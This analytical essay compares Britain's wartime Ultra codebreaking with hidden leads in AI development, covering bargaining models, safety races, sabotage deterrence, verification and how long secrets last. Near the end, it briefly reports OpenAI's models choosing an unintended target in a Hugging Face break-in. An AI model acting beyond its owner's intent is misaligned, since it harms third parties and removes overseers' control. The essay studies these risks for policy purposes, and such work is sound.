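Ultra was mainly information about the enemy, and better information can help a state avoid war. Suppose A and B are equally strong and dispute something worth 1. The harm from war would be 0.1 for A. For B it would be 0.05 if B is determined to fight or 0.25 if B is reluctant, and A thinks the two are equally likely. A determined B will concede up to 0.55 and a reluctant one up to 0.75. If A demands 0.55, it is sure to get it. If A demands 0.75, it has an even chance of getting it and otherwise fights a war worth 0.4, for an average of 0.575. Because this is more than 0.55, A demands 0.75 and accepts a 50% risk of war.

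If A can read B's messages, it demands the most B will accept in each case. There is no war, and A gets 0.65 on average. B gets no more than it would have by fighting.

American codebreakers gave their negotiators this kind of help at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22. Japan's delegates were asking for seven tons of battleships for every ten American tons, but the codebreakers read Japanese telegrams showing that Tokyo would accept six if necessary. The Americans held out for six, and Japan agreed. The two countries were not about to fight, so the case supports the claim about better bargaining more strongly than the claim about peace.

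Decrypts can also reveal where the enemy's submarines and tanks are, which raises the codebreaker's chance of winning but may make peace harder to reach. In the first example, B will concede at most 0.6 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. If reading B's cipher raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, fighting is worth only 0.5 to A. A knows B's limit, so it demands 0.6 and gets it. If reading the cipher raises A's chance to 0.75, fighting is worth 0.65. A knows B will never concede that much, so it fights.

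A state that reads its rival's messages is less likely to start a war by mistake, but it may start one deliberately because its rival misjudges its strength. Reading diplomatic messages probably helps more with bargaining, while reading military orders adds more to hidden strength. Japan had both kinds of advantage in 1904. Its intelligence service understood the Russian forces in the region well, but this could not bring peace while Russia misjudged Japan.

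Good intelligence can also make a state too confident. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub argues that certainty about an opponent makes peace more likely only when the available information justifies it. Leaders and advisers often think their information is more precise than it is. Schub finds this most common when diplomats have no part in making the estimates or when leaders have no combat experience. A state that restricts a secret source to a few officers may exclude its diplomats in this way.

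### Evidence from past conflicts

Lindsey tests his model against two wars. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American planners expected about 10,000 dead and wounded if they attacked the Iraqi army in Kuwait head-on. Iraqi commanders expected to inflict several thousand casualties, after which they thought the United States would negotiate. The Americans instead planned to go around it through the desert, expecting 3,000 to 5,000 casualties. They could have shown Iraq that this was possible, since most of the satellite navigation receivers they used were commercial models. They kept quiet so that Iraq would leave its best forces in the wrong place.

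Lindsey has good evidence that Iraq did not expect the flank attack, but he can only infer that knowing about it would have made Iraq more willing to bargain. Saddam Hussein might instead have moved his troops and stayed in Kuwait.

In Lindsey's other case, a state overestimated its rival. In early 1756 Britain feared a French invasion across the Channel, although France had given up any such plan by January. Britain kept an unnecessarily strong fleet at home and left Minorca, its Mediterranean base, poorly defended. France then attacked Minorca, and Britain declared war. Britain's false belief that France was strong in the Channel had made an attack on Minorca more attractive. But the two countries were already fighting in North America, so this mistake helped spread a conflict that had begun for other reasons.

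In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke described a problem with large statistical studies of war. If states fight because they are uncertain, the same uncertainty must also exist in crises that end peacefully. Otherwise, governments could tell in advance which crises would lead to war. A researcher who knows no more than the governments did cannot tell which ones would either.

Governments also choose how much to learn, which makes the statistics still harder to interpret. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can secretly pay to learn its own strength, for example through military exercises, before its rival makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the model, war is most likely when learning is moderately expensive, because the rival cannot tell whether the state has learned anything. But secret knowledge sometimes prevents a war, because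 a state that finds it is weaker than it thought may accept an offer it would otherwise have refused. Even if the bargaining theory is right, secrecy could therefore accompany either more war or less.

Gibilisco and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Tchaouchev of fifteenth-century cannon. Early uncertainty about how well cannon worked fuelled conflict, and later demonstrations in battle reduced it by bringing states closer to agreement about their power. This partly supports the idea that disagreement about a new technology causes wars. But a state may be defeated without learning that its cipher was broken, whereas anyone could see the damage a cannon had done to a wall.

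None of these studies measures h from the bargaining example. To do that, historians would need each government's own estimate of its chance of winning before each crisis, including crises that ended without war. If the theory is right, war should be more frequent when the two estimates add up to much more than 1. Few leaders write down a number, as the Japanese chief of staff did in 1904, and a government that avoided war has less reason to explain afterwards what it was hiding.

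## Whether hidden AI leads would stabilise great-power competition

A race for powerful AI could lead to war. It could also lead to an accident that harms everyone, if a state that is afraid of losing skips safety work. A hidden lead affects these two dangers differently, because a rival that does not know it is behind has less reason to attack the leader but also less reason to stop racing.

### Racing and accidents

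In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model the danger of accidents when two states compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state begins with a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work takes resources away from the race, so a state's performance is k = x − s. The winner uses the technology, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

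A state values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values the rival's success at 1 − η, where η is enmity, or how much the state minds losing. If η is 1, the rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The first state wins with probability

P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where m is decisiveness, a measure of how surely a small lead wins. If m is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. If m is very large, the state with the better performance almost always wins.

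The table gives results for η = 0.9. The last two columns describe two states that know they have equal capability. Solving the model for them gives a safety level of 2/(mη), up to a maximum of 1.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a performance lead of 0.2 wins | Safety chosen by equal states | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 0.44 | 56% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.22 | 78% |
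| 20 | 98% | 0.11 | 89% |

A decisive race is usually more dangerous because cutting safety gives a competitor a much better chance of winning. The percentages illustrate this, but they depend on the chosen numbers and are not forecasts.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then compare races in which both capabilities are public with races in which each state knows only its own. Publicity has opposite effects depending on the gap between the states. If they learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful and still expect to win. With m at 5 and a capability gap of 1, the leader chooses full safety and wins about 84% of the time, so the chance of disaster is only about 10%. If the states learn that they are level, each cuts safety to get ahead, and the chance of disaster is 56%. When capabilities are private, a weak state cannot tell how far behind it is, so it takes more risk than it would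 if it knew, and sometimes wins by luck.

On balance, publicity makes the race safer unless the race is highly decisive. In the main example, the effect reverses when decisiveness (m) reaches 6, where a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, had earlier modelled a race that the better performer always wins. The newer model reaches this case as m grows without limit. Suppose both capabilities are public, the leader is ahead by 0.45 and η is 0.9. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its success is worth 0.1 to the rival and happens half the time, so losing is worth 0.05 to the rival. The rival would therefore cut its own safety as far as 0.05 to win. That would only bring it level, because the leader's extra safety uses up its whole advantage of 0.45. The leader cannot be any safer without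 risking defeat. With a lead of only 0.09, the highest safety level it could choose on the same terms would be 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90%.

Making capabilities public can raise the risk of disaster in this limiting case. If capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 3, the average chance of disaster is 27% when they are public and 13% when they are private. Secrecy helps because a strong state stays careful even when its rival is nearly as strong. This benefit depends on capabilities varying widely. If they lie between 0 and 1.2, the average chance of disaster is 56% when they are public and 58% when they are private.

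A hidden lead does not quite match either kind of race, because a laboratory with an unreleased model can measure its rivals' released models while they cannot measure its own. If it is far ahead, it has time to be careful, but its rivals may think the race is close and cut corners. Their haste matters more if the losing side's tests can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the overall risk is higher in that case, because each state's caution holds back only that state, while all of them share the benefit. A laboratory that is far ahead should therefore want its rivals to know, while one that is only just ahead should not. But if leaders followed this rule, rivals would take silence as a sign that the race was close.

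Some Cold War races fit the model. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of long-range missiles it did not have. The US Air Force believed the boasts, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. After the Soviets launched Sputnik in 1957, the Americans could see that they were slightly behind, and they launched their own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race.

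These cases are a weak test because they show how fast states built things, not how much safety work they skipped. The missile case also partly counts against the model, because learning the truth did not end the build-up. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, offers more direct evidence of haste in AI. Miles Brundage writes that outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing procedures explain part of the change. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards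 if competitors did.

Nobody has measured how decisive a lead in AI would be. While the leading companies keep overtaking one another, a small lead makes little difference, and making leads public should help stability. If AI began to speed up its own development enough for leads to grow, even a small lead might matter a great deal. Making it public could then become dangerous, just when rivals most wanted to know who was ahead.

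### Whether a lead would provoke war

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the others through AI. Rivals would fear that the state might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. They could start by spying on the project and secretly spoiling its training runs, then openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. Burying the data centre to protect it would be slow and expensive, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already exists.

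The threat of sabotage deters a state from pursuing an AI lead only if rivals can see the attempt coming. Suppose the state would gain four times as much from success as it would lose from sabotage. It then expects to gain by going ahead unless the chance of sabotage is at least 80%. If rivals have a 90% chance of noticing in time and an 80% chance of acting once they notice, the chance of sabotage is 72%, so the threat would not deter the state.

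Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage to warn states of a rival's progress in AI. They think a zero-day vulnerability in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace chat program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. But rivals need to know what a model can do, and they cannot tell that from the size of a data centre. The threat of sabotage would fail if a lead stayed hidden until it was decisive, and a false alarm could lead to an attack on an ordinary commercial service.

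Sarah Kreps thinks the wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields, is the most dangerous time. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer rivals cannot see each other's progress, the more chances they have to miscalculate. She would therefore prefer AGI to arrive quickly and in view of other governments, which could use it to forecast how an opponent would interpret their actions.

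Shortening the wait would not reduce the total risk of war if haste raised the yearly risk enough. For example, ten years at a yearly risk of 1% carry a total risk of about 10%, while three years at 4% carry about 12%. Kreps's argument therefore depends on governments being able to follow one another's test results and use of compute, which a hidden lead would prevent.

Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can actually do. A government may launch a preventive attack because it thinks a rival is about to win, even if winning would bring no decisive advantage. If he is right, a company that falsely claims a breakthrough is more likely to provoke an attack than one that makes a breakthrough and keeps quiet. Mueller also points out that a country that is behind may not want to attack. China might prefer to let American companies do the pioneering work, then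 steal the results and put them to use faster.

James Fearon, whose bargaining theory explains how hidden strength can cause war, doubts that AI could give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. A nuclear power can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which is why North Korea is hard to invade despite its tiny economy. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once, in an operation it could never properly test. If the defender has 200 weapons in separate places and AI gives the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 200 is only 13%. At 99.9% for each weapon it would be 82%, but the attacker could not find out beforehand which figure was right.

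This calculation assumes that each strike succeeds or fails independently, but a cyberattack on the whole command system might disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that the defender could isolate its systems better, use decoys or find other ways to deliver its bombs. These countermeasures take time, and a defender that does not know about the attacker's lead has less reason to start on them. A hidden lead thus weakens his argument where it relies on the defender adapting, but the attacker would still doubt that the strike would work. Fearon also accepts that AI could help a state seize territory in a conventional war, for example over Taiwan.

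Eric Drexler draws a more hopeful conclusion from this kind of doubt in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. A state cannot be sure how good its rival's AI is, what the rival's spies have stolen, or whether its own new weapons will work in battle. He thinks this uncertainty will last, and that it gives states unsure of winning good reason to cooperate. Losing that uncertainty could be more dangerous, because a state that saw it was losing might do something desperate, such as exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude off its rival's coast, which could destroy the electronics in data centres far inland.

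### Where the arguments part

Kreps and Drexler disagree less about uncertainty than they seem to, because they focus on different kinds. Kreps worries mainly that states will misread each other's abilities and intentions, while Drexler is hopeful because neither side can be sure of winning. With a hidden lead, the rival may still misjudge the leading state, while the leading state has better grounds for expecting to win and so less reason to cooperate. The leading state may also be too sure of its information, as Schub found that leaders often are.

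The effect of a lead on peace depends on whether it can be decisive and on how the rival misjudges it.

| | Rival underestimates the lead | Rival overestimates the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lead can be decisive | The rival does not try to stop it until too late | The rival attacks or sabotages the project earlier than it needs to |
| Lead cannot be decisive | The rival concedes too little in a dispute, which may lead to a limited war | The rival may start a war over a threat that does not exist |

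Fearon's argument implies that the top row is unlikely between nuclear powers if they look after their forces. In the bottom row, secrecy could still cause a war in two ways.

Rivals have both underestimated and overestimated each other's weapons programmes, and history does not show that either error is more common. The CIA expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, while the US Air Force greatly overestimated Soviet missiles. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

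There are reasons to expect AI leads to be exaggerated. Mueller notes that companies have strong incentives to play up what AGI will do, because this attracts investment. Rivals may also credit a government with everything its companies can do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. But these reasons apply to leads that companies talk about, and a lead that nobody mentions is easier to underestimate.

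Rivals could correct such mistakes by showing each other what they have, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think this would reveal too much. Inspectors can check a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's army, because nuclear facilities are separate from most other things. AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, and its civilian and military forms look alike. An inspector with enough access to check an agreement might also learn about algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. A trusted tester who reported only a model's scores would reveal less, but the rival could still learn from them how close the race was.

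Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel and agree to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by running it on separate hardware or marking it digitally. Rockets provide a precedent. American and Soviet missiles and space launchers were set up in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space launchers were still above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. The proposal would make declared weapons easier to count, but it would not expose a powerful model that a laboratory used only for research. A state could also hide a military system by leaving off the mark.

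### Reassuring a rival

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise is a weak assurance when the government could gain so much by breaking it. If the government would lose 10 units of value in reputation by breaking the promise but gain 100 by using its advantage, adversaries should expect it to break the promise. The officials who made the promise may also leave office, or change their minds once they have so much power.

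Restraint can still help, because adversaries are not certain that they face a threat. Suppose an adversary sees a 30% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it against the adversary. The overall risk is 6%. If the adversary would attack only when the risk was above 5%, the United States could prevent an attack by lowering the adversary's estimate that it would use the advantage from 40% to 30%, which would reduce the overall risk to 4.5%.

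Reassuring the adversary is much harder if the advantage already exists in secret. The holder cannot make a believable promise about it without revealing it, which would raise the adversary's first two estimates. If both rose to 90%, the overall risk would be about 24% even if the third stayed at 30%. The holder would need to give a far stronger assurance, such as making itself unable to carry out the threat.

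In *Part III*, the last of three reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that computer chips could provide such assurances. Each AI chip would have a tamper-resistant processor beside it that could prove how the owner had used the chip, or block certain uses. States could use these processors to preserve a balance of power, perhaps by limiting the compute that goes into each model or letting each bloc switch off the others' chips. Alternatively, a leading state could keep its lead but guarantee not to build weapons that threatened other states' sovereignty. Aarne and Petrie think leading states would much prefer the second kind of guarantee. States that were behind might insist on a balance of power while they still had the military and economic strength to bargain.

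Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that limits on compute would not stop a state with a better training method from pulling ahead. A chip would also have difficulty detecting whether the drone it controlled carried parcels or bombs. The system would need an international body to approve designs, oversee factories and track chips. Even careful inspectors could miss sabotage. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have about a 37% chance of testing none of the compromised ones.

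The guarantees could even create a new hidden lead. A state that secretly bypassed the protection on large numbers of chips could escape the rules while everyone else still followed them and trusted a compromised system, much as Germany trusted Enigma.

Talks require no new hardware. Mueller recommended in 2025 that the United States and China look for common interests in reducing AI risks, and in September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. Such talks are unlikely to settle who is ahead, because each side has reasons to misstate its strength and the other knows this. They are better suited to problems where both sides benefit from honesty.

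One such problem is telling an accident from an attack. After the Hugging Face break-in became public, OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own models. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, a quick and believable explanation might have prevented retaliation. The governments could also agree on how they would respond to different kinds of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this necessary to keep a small attack from escalating. Fearon thinks the governments share an interest in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists, though he expects monitoring to be difficult. The governments could work on all of these problems even if one were hiding a lead, because neither would have to reveal its best model.

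## Where the comparison with Ultra fails

Robbin Laird, writing for Defense.info, makes a good case for comparing Bletchley with AI. Bletchley's codebreakers had to keep adapting to new German machines and procedures, so they never solved Enigma for good. The Bombe depended on engineers who improved it as results came back and analysts who learned which problems suited it. Laird expects AI to follow the same pattern. Rivals will attack each other's data and exploit weaknesses in each other's models, so an army that has learned to use its models will do better than one that only buys the best. Governments will also have to decide what to share with allies and companies, as Britain did with Ultra. Laird himself warns against thinking that one secret breakthrough can win a war.

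Laird's comparison fits open contests better than hidden ones. Drone warfare in Ukraine matches his account of moves and countermoves. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) describes how Ukraine got round Russian jamming in 2024 with software that locks a drone onto a target in its camera picture. In 2025 Russia regained the advantage by controlling drones through fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam. But each army could see the other's drones, whereas Germany changed its cipher procedures mainly to guard against theft, without knowing what Bletchley could do.

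A hidden AI lead differs from Ultra in several ways that affect how long it lasts and how dangerous it is.

| Property | Ultra | Hidden lead in AI | Is the AI lead easier or harder to hold? | Is it more or less dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is hidden | Knowledge of the enemy's messages | A general ability | Easier, if the holder limits its uses | More |
| Countermeasure | A new cipher or better procedures | Catching up in research | Easier | More |
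| Holder | A state at war | Companies with customers and investors | Harder | Less, between states |
| Near rivals | Made little difference | Several, often months behind | Harder | Less risk of domination, more of haste |
| Visible inputs | Few that Germany could see | Large data centres | Harder to hide the effort, not the result | More |
| Growth over time | Codebreakers started again with each new key | May compound or evaporate | Depends on which | More, if it compounds |
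| Ability to act | None | Can do things its owner did not intend | Harder | More |

### What is hidden and how a rival can respond

Ultra was useful only against people who used the broken ciphers, whereas a better general model is useful against any rival, and in fields its developer never had in mind. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), notes that models have tended to improve at mathematics, programming and writing at the same time. If this continues, the first group to pass one threshold will also be the first to pass many others. A rival that discovers one use of the lead may still know nothing about the others.

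Using a hidden model in more ways also produces more clues that it exists. If a laboratory uses the model in ten ways, each with an independent 5% chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure is about 40%. The laboratory can lower that chance by keeping to uses with good cover, such as its own research.

Germany could have shut out the codebreakers by changing its ciphers, but a company facing a rival's better AI model can only try to catch up, and learning the rival's method may not be enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that if one company has ten times the compute of another and both benefit equally from the same trick, the gap is still tenfold. An AI laboratory would therefore lose much less than Bletchley would have if its secret were exposed. But a rival that cannot cancel the leader's advantage has more reason to consider sabotage or war.

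A thief would also gain more from stealing an AI model than from stealing a Bombe. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that an adversary could match years of work and enormous spending by stealing one file of model weights. A stolen Bombe would have warned Germany to change its ciphers, but it would not have let Germany read British ones. Stolen weights give the thief the model's abilities, although the owner can still use the model against everybody else.

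### Companies and their competitors

Britain used Ultra every day while hiding it from the enemy, but a company that hides a model gives up the income from selling it, and an army gains little from a model it has not put to use. Goldman and Grossman argue that a working model in the field always has more operational value than a better one still in the laboratory. Fielding a model, however, puts it in more hands and more places, where spies may reach it.

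The US Defense Department wants to adopt commercial models within thirty days of their public release. An army that does this starts with models its rivals can already test. Commercial ownership therefore makes a lead harder to hide and less dangerous between states. The danger returns if a company keeps its best model to itself. Even the company's own government may then not know what the model can do, whereas the British government controlled Ultra from the start.

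Ultra's value did not depend on how good Germany's own codebreakers were, but an AI lead shrinks when a competitor improves, even if the competitor doesn't know the lead exists. If one rival has a 10% chance each month of matching the leader, the lead has a 53% chance of lasting six months. With five such rivals, all independent, the chance is 4%. Real laboratories read the same papers, so their progress is correlated and the true figure would be somewhat higher.

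Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet decided, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world that a clever person or AI can find without stealing anything. Ultra depended partly on a technological secret, the weakness of Enigma. Lieutenant Frowein found it once the German navy asked him to look. AI companies are already looking for better training methods, so a competitor may find the leader's method without suspecting the leader has it.

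Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Chinese researchers are innovative, and that distillation is far from the only reason their companies keep up. If so, an American company could stop every theft and still lose its lead. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher quoted by Fast Company Middle East, thinks "the moat is shrinking" between the best closed models and those anyone can download. When several competitors are close, one is less likely to dominate, but each has a reason to skip safety work.

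The leader in AI may not know how close its competitors are. Britain could read some of what the Germans wrote about their own ciphers, whereas an AI laboratory has no comparable view of its rivals. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute, cites the shock over DeepSeek as a reason to doubt that great powers would notice a rival nearing a critical threshold. A laboratory could believe it has a hidden lead when a competitor has quietly done the same work.

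Rivals can see a large data centre, but Pruet and colleagues think an advance made inside a small one may be essentially invisible from outside. Rivals then know enough to be afraid but can't judge the threat, which may be more dangerous than either full knowledge or none.

### Whether anyone can monopolise AI ideas

Few hidden leads in AI could last if ideas always spread within weeks. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and research scientist, comes close to this view in an article for the Modern War Institute. He notes that the physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for decades, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because the materials are scarce and governments can control them. AI chips, by contrast, are commercial products, and some get past export controls. AI ideas also spread in unusual detail because laboratories have published training methods as well as general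 principles. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced new versions within weeks.

Dotterrer estimates that frontier abilities reach consumer hardware within twelve months. He concludes that a country should think of its advantage as the speed at which it puts new ideas to use, not as a stockpile of discoveries.

His evidence comes from ideas that people published or leaked, so it cannot show how many useful methods companies have kept to themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), by Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni, approaches this question indirectly. They analysed 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025, and separated the effects of compute, progress shared by the whole field, and the company that developed each model.

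Company effects accounted for 14% to 34% of the variation in scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Shared progress accounted for 3% to 10%. It had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute, but the models differed so much in compute that shared progress explained little of the variation. The company effects suggest that some developers know things others do not, though better data or more skilful staff could also explain these effects.

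At the frontier, however, scale alone explains 80% to 90% of performance, according to MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026). So private methods seem to matter least among the companies most likely to hold an important lead. But the evidence covers only released models, so it would miss a powerful method used in an unreleased model.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), argues that companies can protect their methods, though doing so has drawbacks. Some training tricks leave no sign in the finished model that outsiders could detect. But valuable ideas are often small, and experts at RAND's workshop said that one like the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak in a chat at a party. Protection against the most capable states would require isolated and shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and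 limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. A company that did all this would become more like Bletchley, and its research would probably slow down.

Even if a method stays secret, it loses value as the field advances. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms have made compute about three times as effective each year, while the compute used for frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 15 a year. At that rate, a secret method that triples a company's effective compute gives it a lead of about five months. Dotterrer is therefore probably right that nobody can monopolise an AI idea for years, but a few months could be enough for a company that only needs to build one decisive system.

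### Leads that grow and systems that act

Bletchley had to recover new keys every day, whereas a trained model keeps working without such daily effort. Its lead can still disappear as competitors improve, or compound if the model speeds up its owner's research.

Google's early systems for storing and analysing huge amounts of data show how a company can renew its lead without speeding up dramatically. Google unveiled its file system in 2003, but Goldman and Grossman say competitors had nothing comparable to use until the free program Hadoop appeared. By then Google had moved on to the next generation. It stayed ahead by replacing what its competitors were copying, so it did not need to keep the old design secret.

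The speed of improvement also affects the risk of a preventive attack. Pruet and colleagues think a country that is permanently behind has little reason to attack if AI brings its benefits gradually, but more reason if a small lead can suddenly become decisive. They also describe an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which is extraordinary in a few narrow fields, such as computer security, and ordinary elsewhere.

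The Bombe tested the settings people gave it. An AI model can decide much more once somebody has given it a goal. Laird understates this difference by treating present AI as similarly bounded on the grounds that it cannot set a new political or strategic goal by itself. According to an account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, Carter Leffer asked Astra only to see whether it could break any of the unsolved Enigma messages on a website. The model chose the message that seemed most promising and tried many approaches. It then guessed that the text contained the place name ROSENOW twice, wrote its own simulated Bombe and found the key.

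Unlike Ultra's decrypts, a model that can choose its own targets can choose one its owner never intended, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. That may expose its owner's hidden lead, and the victim may mistake it for a deliberate attack.

### Where the comparison stays close

Reading a rival's protected messages is the use of AI most like Ultra. *The computing factory that defeated the cipher* (Zaaiman, 2026) describes how Bletchley broke into Enigma by guessing routine phrases, especially in weather reports. Astra used the same technique in guessing a place name. Modern ciphers are much harder to break than Enigma, but if a model did find a way into modern traffic, its owner would need cover, just as Britain did.

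Finding software flaws is nearly as close a match to Ultra, because a patch would end the advantage as a new cipher would have ended Bletchley's. But the owner of the best model may have less of a monopoly than Bletchley did. Goldman and Grossman cite evidence that smaller, specialised models found some of the same serious flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, so a competitor may not need an equally good general model to find them.

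Pruet and colleagues describe a more alarming possibility, in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had first gone to sea, the field would have made a century's progress at the old rate. A country that could secretly track its rival's submarines would benefit from the rival's ignorance, as the Allies did from Germany's. But a navy cannot replace its submarines as quickly as it can change a cipher, so the hidden advantage would last longer than Ultra. It would also be far more dangerous, because these submarines are meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation.

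Ultra is a poor comparison for economic growth. If AI raised a country's growth from 2% to 10% a year, its economy would be about 46% larger after five years than if growth had stayed at 2%. Trading partners would almost certainly notice, but knowing about the growth would not let them reverse it.

Mass-produced weapons are also unlike Ultra, because they are hard to keep secret. They need factories, suppliers and trained crews, and the enemy sees them in the first battle if not before. The Allied superiority in tanks and aircraft at Alamein is a better precedent for them, since it still helped the Allies after the Germans knew about it. One component of such a weapon can still resemble Ultra for a time. For example, the software that helped Ukrainian drones operate despite jamming could have been secret until Ukraine first used it.

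### Why Ultra is an unusual case

Ultra is famous because it worked for years, the Allies won the war, and insiders eventually wrote about it. Captured German records also let historians learn what the Germans had believed. Few secret advantages leave so much evidence. The German navy read Allied convoy signals for more than a year, but far fewer people have heard of this.

This selection can make secret leads look much more durable than they are. Suppose that 80 out of 100 leads collapse within a year and 20 last much longer. If historians learn of one in twenty of the short leads and half of the long ones, they know of 4 short leads and 10 long ones. Long leads then make up 71% of the known cases, although they are only 20% of all cases.

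Historians may also underestimate how long secrets last. Governments have good reason to conceal sources that still work, so the best secrets may be missing from the record. If historians heard of 40 of the 80 short leads but only one of the 20 long ones, they would think that secrets almost never last. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can tell which error is larger.

Ultra proves that a large hidden lead can last for years, even against an able and suspicious enemy, but it doesn't show how often that would happen. To estimate that, historians would need a list of all attempts, not just successes, such as every foreign cipher an agency tried to read over ten years, with the dates when it gained and lost access. An agency could compile this list from its own files, but it could not safely publish the entries for ciphers it was still reading.
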